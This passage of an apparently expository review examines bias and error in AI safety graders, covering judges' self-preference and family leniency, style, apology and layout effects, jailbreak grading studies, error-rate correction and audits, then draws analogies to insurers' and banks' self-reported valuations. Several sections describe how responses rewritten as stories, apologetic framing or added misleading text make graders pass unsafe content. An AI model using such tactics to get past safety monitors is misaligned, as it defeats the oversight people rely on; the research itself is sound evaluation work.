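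### How much is ordinary judging error

A judge that could not solve a problem may also be unable to tell which of two solutions is right. If it then picks its own wrong answer half the time, it will look biased even though it is guessing. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested for this in reproductions of four earlier studies. They took cases in which the judge's own answer was worse than a competitor's, replaced the judge's answer with a similarly poor one from a third model, and asked the judge to choose again. They counted as self-preference only how much more often the judge chose its own answer than the replacement.

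Llama-3.1-8B gave its own inferior answers on AlpacaEval a 39.1% chance of being the better one. Its baseline, the chance it gave other models' inferior answers, was 32.3%, so authorship accounted for only 6.8 points. Over 37,448 comparisons, the baseline accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods would have reported. In 44% of the experiments, the bias that remained after subtracting the baseline was zero or negative. When judging news summaries, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 preferred other models' inferior summaries to their own.

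Larger models kept more of their bias after the correction. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, Qwen2.5-72B still had an excess of 19.3 points and Llama-3.3-70B still had 23.3, though each figure is based on fewer than 60 questions. Most of the judges were from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families, which developers have long since replaced. The correction therefore casts more doubt on older claims than on newer results. Pombal and colleagues already compare a judge's own failures with other models' failures, and guessing does not explain how GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its answers.

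In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) also found no self-preference in newer models, using a task that involved no writing. Ten models each picked 20 items, 30 times over, from a list of 200 ready-made story ingredients, such as an event or a character. The models then rated all 300 selections on a seven-point scale without knowing which model had made each one. The selections did differ by model, as a simple classifier identified the source half the time, compared with 10% by chance.

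In the raw scores, Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points higher than the rest, GPT-5.5 0.86 points higher and Claude Opus 4.7 0.51 points higher, while Grok 4.3 rated its own 0.67 points lower. These gaps don't prove bias in either direction, because a judge's selections may really be better or worse than the rest. Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the severity of each judge, and excluded Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which gave nearly everything the same scores. After the adjustment, the other eight judges rated their own selections an average of 0.003 points higher.

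With all ten judges, the estimate was 0.18 points. An analysis that let each judge have its own bias found no significant average bias but large differences between judges. An average near zero may therefore combine some judges that favour themselves with others that do the opposite. A developer usually relies on one grader, and the average is a poor guide to that grader's bias.

### A test on child safety

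Few of these experiments involved anything like a safety evaluation. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It measures how often models mishandle requests that put children at risk, such as one for a message designed to win a child's trust. Three judges, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, score each response from 1 to 5, and a weighted average of 1.7 or more counts as a failure. Of the seven models tested, Claude Fable 5 failed least often, on 2.3% of the requests, and GPT-5.4 most often, on 58.0%.

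Claude models did best, and Claude Opus 4.6 had 70% of the weight in the judges' average. To check whether this weighting had decided the outcome, Krishna-Kumar and colleagues recalculated the rates with equal weights, without Opus, and with each judge alone. The comparison between models stayed much the same except when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only judge. Gemini also agreed least with the human annotators.

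Judges were still somewhat lenient towards models from their own family. In a regression on 7,489 individual verdicts that controlled for each judge's strictness and each model's failure rate, the odds of a judge flagging a response were about 30% lower when the response came from its own family (a log-odds coefficient of −0.35). If an unrelated judge would flag 5% of a model's responses, a related judge with this leniency would flag about 3.6%.

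Both findings can be true because most gaps between models were large. A shift of one or two points could reorder Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.1 and Kimi K2, whose failure rates all lay between 31.9% and 33.6%, but the other four models were too far apart to swap places. Such a shift matters more in a system card, where the developer reports the failure rate itself. A shift of 1.4 points is almost as large as the 1.67-point gap between Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. If a Claude grader scored both of those models, it would probably be lenient to both, and much of the gap would remain. In a comparison with a competitor's model, only the Claude model would benefit from that leniency.

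### Why judges favour their own outputs, and what reduces it

AI judges can favour their own developer's models even when they are not told which model wrote an answer. In their main medical test, Ansari and colleagues hid all model names. When they showed the names for 200 of the questions, the bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 positions, so hiding the names had not reduced it.

Labels had a much stronger effect on Chae and colleagues' judges. Telling a judge that a selection was "your own selection" instead of the work of "another language model" raised its average score from about 4.5 to 4.9, regardless of who had made the selection. All ten judges gave higher scores under the label "your own". The two results are compatible, since a model may not connect a product name with itself, and a famous name can raise other judges' scores, which narrows the gap between them and the model's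 own judge. Developers should keep any hint of authorship out of the grader's prompt, but should not expect this to remove the bias.

Writing style is a more likely cause. Chae and colleagues found no self-preference on average when the models wrote nothing. When Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in a single style before judging, the DBG score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points for Llama-3.1-8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 for Llama-3.1-70B. The content of the answers presumably explains some of what remained. Training two different models on the same conversations also reduced the bias in both, which suggests that judges favour the habits they learned in training. Rewriting is risky in a safety test because a small wording change can add or remove the harmful part of a reply.

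Researchers have proposed other causes of self-preference, including a judge's ability to recognise its own text and a tendency to favour text that is predictable to it. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was correlated with self-recognition and output length, but less with predictability. Asking judges to reason before they answer has not reliably reduced the bias. Roytburg and colleagues found that the bias fell in some models and rose in others, particularly in the Qwen family.

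In Pombal and colleagues' comparison, self-preference was much stronger when judges chose between two answers than when they checked one answer against a rubric, which is how most safety graders work.

Combining judges from different families reduces the bias further. When Pombal and colleagues replaced single judges with a majority vote of five on IFEval, self-preference fell and accuracy stayed the same or rose, but some bias remained. The quality of the judges contributed more than the variety of families. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) found that all twelve of their image-caption judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, favoured their own captions, and some also favoured captions from related models that shared components or training data. A weighted combination of judges reduced these preferences without losing accuracy.

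Averaging several judges' scores reduces one judge's bias but doesn't remove it. In an average of five equally weighted judges, one that is 5 points too generous still adds 1 point. A developer can avoid this by leaving the tested model's whole family off the panel, which goes further than Anthropic's advice to score with a different model. If human scores exist for part of the data, Spiliopoulou and colleagues suggest estimating γ and λ there and subtracting them from the grader's scores on the rest. The estimates have to come from the grader in use, because biases differ so much between models, and even Claude Opus 5, one of the newest judges in these experiments, is older than the models in Anthropic's latest system cards.

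### The developer's choices

The self-preference measured in these experiments is a property of the judge and does not depend on what anyone stands to gain. Under the definition used for valuations, it is a constant bias that happens to benefit a developer who grades its own models. It becomes favourable drift if the developer picks a grader because of this bias, or keeps the grader after learning that another would report more failures.

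A developer could get a flattering score even without self-preference. If it used a competitor's model as the grader, it would still write the rubric, set the threshold and decide when to stop revising. For *CAREBench*, Krishna-Kumar and colleagues tried six ways of prompting and combining the same three judges, with different rules for what counts as a failure, and kept the one that agreed best with human labels. A team under pressure to release a model could run the same search and keep the version with the fewest failures. None of the methods for measuring self-preference would detect this, because they take the judge and its instructions as given.

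Detecting it would require an experiment on developers. Researchers could give several teams the same transcripts, models and human labels, and ask each team to build a safety grader. Half the teams would earn a bonus for accuracy and half for a low rate of unsafe responses. The researchers would then compare the graders on labels that no team had seen. None of the experiments above varied the stake or the tuning target in this way. No other 2026 study of safety grading appears to have done so, although a small or very recent one would be easy to miss.

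## Tests of safety graders against human labels

An impartial grader can still make mistakes. Researchers test for these by comparing graders' verdicts with human labels and calculating how often graders pass unsafe responses (the miss rate) and flag safe ones (the false alarm rate). A model looks safer than it is if misses outnumber false alarms, and less safe than it is if false alarms outnumber misses.

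Most of these tests use responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. Graders mark some harmful responses as safe and some safe responses as harmful. Which error is more common depends on the grader and on how the tested model writes.

### The same content in another style

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four open safety graders on 100 responses, half of which a majority of three annotators had labeled unsafe. They then had another model rewrite every response as a list, a news report or a story, and measured the graders' errors again. Rewriting the responses as stories changed the results most.

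| Grader | Miss rate, original | Miss rate, story | False alarm rate, original | False alarm rate, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |

Each rate comes from 50 responses, so the 0.24 rise in the HarmBench classifier's miss rate means it went from 6 misses to 18. Three graders became more lenient with stories. LLaMA Guard became stricter, but its three extra false alarms could easily be due to chance. The news style doubled the HarmBench classifier's misses, while lists made all four graders slightly more accurate.

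Style matters because AI models differ in how they write. Suppose two models each give unsafe answers to 5% of prompts, but one writes plainly and the other writes in a storytelling style. With the HarmBench classifier's error rates, the reported unsafe rate would be 25.3% for the first and 16.5% for the second, a gap of almost nine points that would come entirely from the grader.

Eiras and colleagues also added text to the responses that was meant to mislead the grader, and left the harmful content in place. WildGuard, the most accurate of the four graders on the original responses, then missed all 50 unsafe ones. This is a worst case because it requires someone to target the grader.

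A change as small as an added apology can change a grader's verdict. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked 11 general-purpose models from five families which of two responses was safer, or whether they were equally safe. In one test, the second response was a copy of the first with an apology at the start, so the right answer was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic copy more often than the original by 97 percentage points, and GPT-4o did so by 83. Command R Plus was almost unaffected, and Command R chose the original more often by 49 points.

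The effect was smaller in a more realistic test, which compared responses from two different models and added apologies to one model's responses. The apologies raised that model's win rate by 15 points with GPT-4 Turbo as the grader, and the win rate shifted by more than 2 points with nine of the 11 graders. Making the responses longer without adding content had almost no effect, although researchers often cite a preference for length as a weakness of graders. Swapping the order of the two responses changed win rates by up to 29 points, but this problem does not arise when a grader labels one response at a time.

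Apology bias mostly makes graders err towards "safe", so it would help a model that apologises and then gives the harmful answer anyway. High agreement with people does not rule out this bias. Command R Plus was among the graders least affected by apologies, yet its 62% agreement with the human annotators was the joint lowest of the 11 graders.

Even the layout of a response can affect a grader's verdict. Dev and colleagues ran their stress tests on four graders, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On harmful requests from HarmBench, the graders matched the expected label 72% of the time after a paraphrase, but only 50% to 62% of the time after changes to blank lines, spacing or indentation. But on FORTRESS, a benchmark about threats to national security and public safety, they matched it 58% of the time after a paraphrase and 73% to 83% of the time after layout changes. Each benchmark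 supplied only ten to sixteen items. The tool also counts matches with an expected label, so a grader that misjudged the original response probably loses points on every reformatted copy.

### A different attack or a different model

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) draws on 6,642 human labels, far more than the other studies here. Its researchers sent 100 harmful requests to four open models, both directly and with four kinds of jailbreak. An existing grader, StrongREJECT, picked out the responses it considered harmful. People then scored these from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a score of 3 or more counted as harmful. Only 1,437 reached that level, so about 78% of StrongREJECT's alarms were false. (The paper prints this percentage next to the wrong group, but its distribution of scores fits the counts.)

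Four other graders then judged 2,746 of these responses, half of them harmful. On average, they were right only slightly more than half the time. Accuracy also depended on which model had written the response. When the researchers used no jailbreak, the HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses and 58% of Gemma 27B's.

Moving a grader's pass threshold would not have solved the problem, because a threshold only works if the grader tends to score harmful responses higher than harmless ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, the grader JailJudge scored a random harmful response above a random harmless one 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack, where random scoring would give 50%. Combining graders did not help much either, because on some kinds of request nearly all of them gave the same wrong answer.

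The sample contains only responses that StrongREJECT had flagged, so these results do not mean that half the verdicts in an ordinary safety test are wrong. It leaves out the many plain refusals that almost any grader would label correctly, as well as any unsafe responses that StrongREJECT passed. The conclusion that graders overestimate the success of attacks therefore depends partly on how the researchers chose the sample.

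Repeated attempts can also exaggerate an attack's success rate, regardless of the sample. Some attacks submit many variations of the same request, and researchers count a success if the grader flags any of the responses. With a false alarm rate of 1%, 100 harmless responses have a 63% chance of producing at least one false alarm. In one comparison, an attack of this kind had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after a correction for false alarms.

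A grader's developers can also choose which way it errs. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) combined several AI models into one grader and compared its judgements with human labels on 859 responses to jailbreaks. It missed 16.4% of the unsafe responses and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. This was the best balance among the candidates they tested, and they had deliberately accepted more false alarms to keep misses low. A developer that wanted a flattering score could instead accept more misses to reduce false alarms.

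Two graders can make mostly opposite errors on the same set of records. Dev and colleagues edited records of AI agents at work so that 16 violated a rubric and 16 satisfied it. Claude Opus 4.5 missed five of the violations and wrongly flagged one acceptable record. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed two violations and wrongly flagged four acceptable records. The exact error rates are uncertain with so few records, but a developer could not assume that switching graders would leave its score unchanged.

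### The same response graded twice

Graders sometimes give different verdicts on the same response. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, examined an open-source safety testing tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The tool did not set the grader's temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, so the grader ran at the provider's default of 1.0. Over 20 identical runs, verdicts on some borderline responses disagreed up to about half the time.

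In Tamba's tests, setting the temperature to zero reduced changes in verdicts between runs but didn't eliminate them, contrary to what many developers assume. One or two of seven borderline responses still got different verdicts, even with a setting that forces the model to pick the most likely word every time. Users can no longer set the temperature for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

Variation between repeated runs is mainly random error, and much of it cancels out in a large test. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its votes between runs at temperature zero, yet the models' overall win rates moved by less than a point. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) similarly reports that a flattery grader's individual scores varied much more at higher temperatures, but its average scores ranked the responses equally well.

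If 200 of 10,000 responses are so borderline that the grader is effectively as likely to pass as to fail each one, the reported rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of only 0.07 percentage points. This variation matters more when a few severe cases decide whether a model is released, or when a developer runs the grader several times and keeps the best result.

### How reliable the human labels are

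People disagree about what is safe, so some apparent grader errors are labelling errors or differences of definition. New human annotations of the rewritten responses in *Know Thy Judge* matched the original labels in 99% to 100% of cases, so the labels are a sound basis for the paper's finding about style, at least on 100 fairly clear examples.

Most labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* came from paid annotators who had passed a ten-question quiz. The researchers reviewed 90 of their assignments and agreed with 95% of the harmful-or-harmless decisions. Label errors at that rate could not make an accurate grader appear to perform at chance. The definition of "harmful" may explain more of the disagreement between graders and annotators. Annotators counted a response as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not work, and a grader that requires usable instructions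 would label some of these responses harmless.

Maple and colleagues had nine people label the same 40 responses. Inter-rater reliability was 0.88 for the final verdict but lower for the two judgments it was based on, at 0.54 for whether a response treats the harmful act as acceptable and 0.63 for whether it gives practical help. One person labelled the other 819 responses, so the published error rates reflect how that person tends to label.

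In *Safer or Luckier?*, half of the response pairs were about child sexual abuse. Two specialists labelled each of these and agreed 97% of the time, while three trained annotators compared each of the other pairs. Yet the graders agreed with people on only 62% to 71% of all pairs, and on fewer than 60% of those about self-harm. Part of this gap arose because annotators were encouraged to choose the better-written response if two were equally safe, whereas the graders were told to call a tie.

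Dev and colleagues had no independent human labels. A model rewrote responses to fit a chosen label, another model checked most of them, and a person then reviewed the results. The reviewer accepted the HarmBench and FORTRESS items without edits but corrected 14 of the 16 agent records meant to contain violations. Tamba's test measured only whether verdicts changed, so it needed no labels and does not show which verdict was right.

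Small labelling errors can distort a measured miss rate when unsafe responses are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 responses are unsafe and annotators wrongly label 1% of the safe ones as unsafe. That adds 99 false "unsafe" labels to the 100 correct ones. A perfect grader would pass all 99 and appear to have a miss rate of about 50%.

*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) found that 13 graders rarely changed their verdicts when the prompt defined safety differently from what they had learned in training. If a developer rewrites the rubric to settle differences of definition, the graders may therefore keep applying the definition they learned.

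### Correcting a score for grader errors

As in the earlier example with 10,000 responses, a grader's error rates shift the result:

observed rate = (1 − miss rate) × true rate + false alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Suppose 5% of a model's responses are unsafe and two graders each flag 1% of the safe ones. The first grader misses 40% of the unsafe responses, so it flags 3.95% of all responses as unsafe (3% correctly and 0.95% falsely). The second misses 70%, so it flags 2.45%.

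Solving the equation for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate − false alarm rate) / (1 − miss rate − false alarm rate)

For the first grader, this is (3.95% − 1%) / 0.59, and for the second, (2.45% − 1%) / 0.29, both of which equal 5%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to AI graders. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same relationship to adjust a safety limit. With the first grader, a limit of 5% on the true rate becomes a limit of 3.95% on the observed rate.

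The denominator, known as Youden's J, measures how well the grader separates unsafe responses from safe ones. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags both equally often. The lower J is, the more the correction magnifies errors in the observed rate. An error of half a point becomes 0.8 points with the first grader and 1.7 with the second.

A more serious problem arises if the error rates come from responses unlike those in the test. Suppose the developer measured a miss rate of 40% on clear-cut examples, but the grader misses 70% of the unsafe responses in the actual test. The formula then gives (2.45% − 1%) / 0.59, or about 2.5%, so the "corrected" rate is about half the true rate.

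The MLCommons benchmark shows that a grader's measured error rates can be far from its error rates in use. Maple and colleagues reported unsafe rates of 11.08% for plain requests and 18.65% for jailbreaks. Applying the formula with their grader's measured error rates changes these to −59% and −42%, which are impossible. A grader that flags 37.9% of safe responses and a larger share of unsafe ones must report an unsafe rate of at least 37.9%, so it cannot have made errors at that rate in the benchmark.

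The labelled responses came from 15 prompts and 12 models, while the benchmark used 264 prompts and eight models. Maple and colleagues warn readers not to treat the absolute rates as precise. They instead grade each model relative to a reference model. The comparison removes errors that affect all models equally, but not those that depend on a model's style.

Developers who replace a model but reuse the grader's error rates from the old version assume that the grader judges the new one equally well. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, tested this assumption on AI agents that fix software, where running the code shows whether a fix works. Graders accepted a larger share of failed fixes from more capable agents. Correcting the new version's score with the old version's error rates increased the error in comparisons between versions from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

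Li did not study safety, but if safety graders behave the same way, a developer that keeps its old calibration would understate the failures of each stronger model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that applying the same correction to two models could reverse their ranking on an exam. One grader had a J of 0.38 on one model's biology answers and 0.09 on the other's. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each tested model before trusting a correction. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents stay within their permitted tasks, reports the uncorrected rate as its main result and uses the corrected rate only to check how much grader errors might matter.

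### An audit of the responses that passed

A simpler check for misses is to have people read a random sample of the responses the grader passed. If a share *q* of all passes is unsafe, the chance of finding no unsafe response among 500 is (1 − *q*)⁵⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *q* is 0.6%. If readers find none, the unsafe share of passes is therefore below about 0.6% with 95% confidence. If they find one, the limit rises to about 0.9%.

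In the example with a miss rate of 70%, unsafe responses make up 3.6% of the passes. An audit of 500 passes would turn up about 18 unsafe responses, and the chance of finding none is practically zero. The sample comes from the test itself, so the developer does not have to assume that a separate set of labelled responses resembles those in the test.

The 0.6% limit is a share of the passes, not a miss rate, and it can be large compared with a very low published score. Anthropic reported a harmful response rate of 0.47% for Fable 5.1 with its consumer-site instructions. After a clean audit of 500 passes, the harmful responses the grader missed could still outnumber those it caught. Lowering the limit to 0.05% would take a clean audit of about 6,000 passes.

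The calculation also assumes that the sample is random and that the auditors recognise every unsafe response. If they miss half of these, the limit doubles to 1.2%. An outsider should therefore draw the sample, and at least two people should read each response.

Few studies thoroughly audit the cases that a grader passes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* skipped them because most are plain refusals, although 500 extra labels would have added less than 8% to its total. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), which tests protections for AI agents, sampled both passes and failures. Human reviewers agreed with its two graders on 94% and 98% of the sampled cases, and every error was a false alarm. The paper rightly warns that the graders may still miss failures even though the sample contained no misses.

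### High agreement can hide misses

When unsafe responses are rare, tuning a grader to agree with human labels can make it worse at finding them. Suppose a developer has 1,000 labelled responses, of which 10 are unsafe, and compares three versions:

| Version | Misses | False alarms | Agreement with labels | Reported unsafe rate | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 2 | 20 | 97.8% | 2.8% | 0.78 |
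| Lenient | 7 | 3 | 99.0% | 0.6% | 0.30 |
| Passes everything | 10 | 0 | 99.0% | 0% | 0 |

The true rate of unsafe responses is 1%. A developer that chooses a grader by its agreement with human labels would reject the strict version, although it is the only one that finds most of the unsafe responses. The lenient version agrees with the labels more often because it makes 17 fewer false alarms and only five more misses. It also produces a better safety score, so the team has little reason to question the choice.

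Something similar appears in real data. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six graders to judge the same responses in six languages. On responses about automated decisions and regulated advice, such as financial advice, the grader Command A gave matching safety verdicts 98.7% of the time. Corrected for chance, its agreement was only 0.09, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The grader had given nearly every response the same label, so its verdicts would have matched almost regardless of what the responses said.

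A developer can avoid this problem by labelling many more unsafe responses than a random sample would contain and by reporting the miss rate and false alarm rate separately. With only 10 unsafe responses, even the strict version's measured miss rate of 20% is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 56%. The extra unsafe responses should not all come from responses the grader has already flagged, because that would leave out the ones it misses.

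## The same bond or loan valued by different holders

Researchers can check a grader against human labels, but there is no similar outside answer for a bond that has not traded in weeks. However, several insurers or funds often own the same bond, and each has to report a value for it on the same date. The borrower, interest rate and repayment date are the same for every owner, so any difference between two reported values comes from the owners.

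Comparing whole portfolios would be less informative. If one insurer values its bonds at 98% of face value on average and another at 94%, the first may simply own better bonds. For a single bond, the value that a holder reports has four parts:

reported value = true value + error shared by all holders + the holder's own lean + random error

The first two parts are the same for every holder, so they cancel out when researchers subtract one holder's value from another's. This leaves the difference between the two holders' biases, plus random error that averages out over many bonds. Researchers can therefore measure that difference without knowing the true value.

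Suppose five insurers report values of $96, $96, $96, $97 and $101 for the same $100 bond. The last insurer's value is $5 above the most common one. If all five relied on market data that overstated the bond's value by $3, the gap would still be $5, and a reader couldn't tell from the reports that the bond was worth only $93.

### Insurers that make their own estimates

US insurers file a yearly list of their investments with regulators, with the fair value, level and price source of every security. In *Strategic estimation of asset fair values*, Hanley, Jagolinzer and Nikolova (2018) compared each insurer's value for a security with the consensus value, which is the most common value among all holders of that security. Unlike an average, the consensus value does not move when a few holders report inflated figures.

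Between 2012 and 2014, insurers made their own value estimates for only about 5.6% of their fixed income securities, according to *Fair Value Opinion Shopping or Unbiased Reporting?*, a study of how insurers choose price sources. For the rest, they used third parties such as pricing services and brokers.

Hanley and colleagues found that values were higher when insurers made their own estimates, whichever level they reported. Insurers with stronger reasons to appear financially healthy were more likely to choose self-estimation, and that choice inflated the total value of their portfolios. An insurer that can pick between a broker's price and its own estimate for each bond can use whichever is higher, much as a developer with ten graders can use the one that rates its model safest.

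Insurers carry nearly all their bonds at amortised cost, which is roughly the purchase price adjusted over the life of the bond. These values still matter to them because an insurer that judges a fall in value to be more than temporary has to write the bond down, and for life insurers this reduces regulatory capital. If a bond is now worth about $80, an insurer that paid $100 for it has a reason to report a higher value, while one that paid $78 does not.

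If most holders value a bond at Level 2, an insurer that reports it at Level 3 probably had market data it could have used. Hanley and colleagues found that values in these cases were more inflated and more often estimated by the insurer itself.

Some publicly traded insurers inflated values through self-estimation but reported Level 2 inputs, which may have made the inflation harder to detect. Investors tend to discount values based on lower-quality inputs, so the Level 2 label could make an inflated value more believable. But an insurer can use observable data in its own estimate, so the label alone does not prove that the insurer was hiding the inflation. Still, anyone who checked only Level 3 values would have missed these inflated values.

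The method depends on the consensus value being close to the truth. Hanley and colleagues checked this on corporate bonds for which they had sale prices. The consensus value did not differ significantly from the price at which large investors sold the same bonds at the end of the year. This is good evidence for bonds that trade, but weaker evidence for bonds that hardly ever trade, for which insurers have the most discretion.

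### Large gaps that cancel out

*Auditing the Fair Values of Investment Securities* (Hogan, Stein and Stuber, 2020) applied the same method to 1.32 million holdings of property and casualty insurers from 2012 to 2018. It included only securities with at least five holders. On average, insurers' values were 0.5% of face value above the consensus, or $5 million for every $1 billion of bonds.

Many individual gaps were much larger than this small average. About a quarter of the holdings matched the consensus exactly. Values above the consensus were 16.2% higher on average, and values below it were 16.8% lower. Together these figures imply that about 39% of holdings were above the consensus and 35% below it. More than half of the holdings that missed the consensus were within 5% of it, so a minority of very large gaps must have pulled up the averages. Some of those large gaps may be filing errors.

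Among holdings valued above the consensus, the gap was larger by 80% of the average, or about 13% of face value, when the holder had estimated the value itself. It was larger by 69% of the average, or about 11% of face value, when the holder reported a different level from most other holders. These figures alone do not show a bias, because a careless valuer with no stake would also have larger gaps among the holdings it happened to overvalue. Carelessness is a poor explanation for Hanley and colleagues' result, though, because they compared values that were too low as well as too high.

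Hogan and colleagues suggest that auditors accept large gaps on individual securities if the portfolio total looks reasonable. In safety grading, an overall rate can hide errors too. Two graders could both report that 5% of a model's responses are unsafe while flagging mostly different responses, and only a comparison of individual verdicts would reveal the disagreement.

### Banks that share a loan

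In a syndicated loan, several banks lend jointly to one company. Large banks each estimate the probability that the company will default within a year. Under the Basel II rules, a lower estimate reduces a bank's risk-weighted assets, the total of its loans, each weighted by risk. This raises its Tier 1 capital ratio, which is its core capital divided by its risk-weighted assets.

Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, used confidential data that US supervisors collect on large syndicated loans, covering 14,870 loan facilities, 7,569 borrowers and fifteen banks between 2010 and 2013. For every loan and quarter, they subtracted the median of the banks' risk estimates from each bank's own. The most optimistic bank's estimates were 25% below the median on average, and the most pessimistic bank's were 69% above it.

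Banks with less capital reported lower risk. A bank's default estimates, relative to the other lenders', were about 0.07 points lower for each percentage point decrease in its Tier 1 ratio. Across whole loan portfolios, the difference between low-capital and high-capital banks reached about 1 percentage point. Plosser and Santos calculate that this difference could change the risk-weighted assets of a typical loan by 33%.

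The Basel II formula shows where this figure comes from. The table applies it to a $100 million loan with three years left, on which the bank would lose 35% in a default. These terms are close to the sample average. The last column assumes a capital requirement of 8%.

| Reported probability of default | Risk-weighted assets | Required capital |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | $92 million | $7.4 million |
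| 0.8% | $75 million | $6.0 million |
| 0.5% | $62 million | $5.0 million |

A bank that estimates a 0.5% probability of default instead of 1.5% needs a third less capital for the same loan. But that 100-basis-point gap is between banks with very different capital ratios. A difference of one standard deviation in the sample's Tier 1 ratio, or 2.4 points, corresponds to a difference of about 0.18 points in default estimates. Lowering the estimate by that much on a loan with the median estimate of 0.7% would reduce risk-weighted assets by about 11%.

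The benchmark is also weaker than the one for insurers. A typical loan had only two reporting banks, so the median is the midpoint of their estimates. If one bank reports 1% and the other 2%, the deviations are −0.5 and +0.5 points, regardless of which bank is closer to the truth. The findings therefore concern differences between banks, not their accuracy.

### Honest optimism or a need for capital

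A bank with little capital may report low risk because it wants to meet its capital requirement. Or it may believe its loans are safe and therefore see little need for capital. Either explanation would produce the same correlation between low capital and low reported risk.

To separate the two, Plosser and Santos added bank fixed effects to their analysis of loan portfolios. A fixed effect is a constant for each bank that captures its average lean over the whole period. If a bank always reports default risks 0.2 points below those of its fellow lenders, the fixed effect absorbs the whole gap. With such gaps removed, banks still became more optimistic, relative to the other lenders, when their own capital fell. A stable difference in attitude therefore cannot explain the result by itself, although managers may honestly become more optimistic just as capital runs short.

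Capital also mattered more where a lower estimate was worth more to the bank. The link was stronger for risky loans, where saving the same amount of capital takes a larger cut in the estimate, and for loans that made up a large part of the bank's portfolio. It was weaker for borrowers listed on the stock market, about which outsiders know more. Optimism alone would not obviously explain this pattern.

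Plosser and Santos also compared banks' risk estimates with the interest rates on 4,683 new loans, looking at the banks that had arranged them. A bank that believes a borrower is safe should be willing to charge a low rate. Low-capital banks charged more for each unit of default risk they reported, as though they considered the loans riskier than their estimates implied. This is limited evidence about motive, because a bank that reports lower risk than others on loans with similar interest rates will appear to charge more per unit of risk whatever its reason for reporting less.

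The correlation between the estimates and interest rates is more informative. A bank that is honestly optimistic may report half the default risk that other banks do, but its estimates should still be higher for the loans on which it charges more. Low-capital banks' estimates explained less of the variation in their interest rates, which suggests that these banks used information in pricing that they left out of their reports. But only eight banks had enough loans for this test, and the evidence was statistically weaker than the evidence on capital.

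Other explanations fit less well. If low default estimates were mechanically raising the capital ratio, the banks that reported the lowest risk would have had the highest ratios. Plosser and Santos found the opposite. Poor skill would make estimates inaccurate but would not push them in one direction. The link with capital was even stronger among banks that had just arranged a loan themselves, which have less freedom to avoid taking a share. This makes it less likely that the pattern arose because banks bought into only those loans they considered unusually safe.

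The published version, Plosser and Santos's *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), reaches the same conclusions. Together, these tests are strong evidence that at least part of the gap was favourable drift.

### A newer sample without the capital effect

In more recent data, however, banks with less capital did not report systematically lower risk. *Banking on Disagreement* (Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, 2026) used reports to the Federal Reserve to compare banks' default estimates for the same borrowers between late 2014 and mid-2025. The banks still disagreed widely. When a loan began, the median gap between the highest and lowest estimates was 0.51 percentage points, about 90% of the median estimate.

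Much of the disagreement seems to come from differences in method. Jin and colleagues approximated each bank's risk model from how its estimates varied with borrowers' profitability, debt and size. In the transport industry, the weight on profitability differed about fourfold between banks. The weights hardly changed over time, so banks apparently applied their own methods consistently. That doesn't rule out self-interest, since in Colliard's theory a bank can choose a lenient model once and then apply it to every loan.

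The incentives may have changed between the two periods. Large US banks now undergo regular stress tests, and Jin and colleagues note that the Federal Reserve can respond to systematic errors by requiring larger loss reserves or restricting dividends. In Fischer and Verrecchia's model, such penalties should reduce bias. The two studies also used different benchmarks. Plosser and Santos compared each bank's estimates with those of its fellow lenders, whereas Jin and colleagues compared the reported estimates with those they would expect from the bank's own model. Jin and colleagues say they cannot fully rule out bias.

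The 33% figure shows how far estimates could move in 2010–2013, when the rules set no specific penalty for a poorly performing model, so it would be wrong to cite it as a description of banks today.

### Issuers and mutual funds

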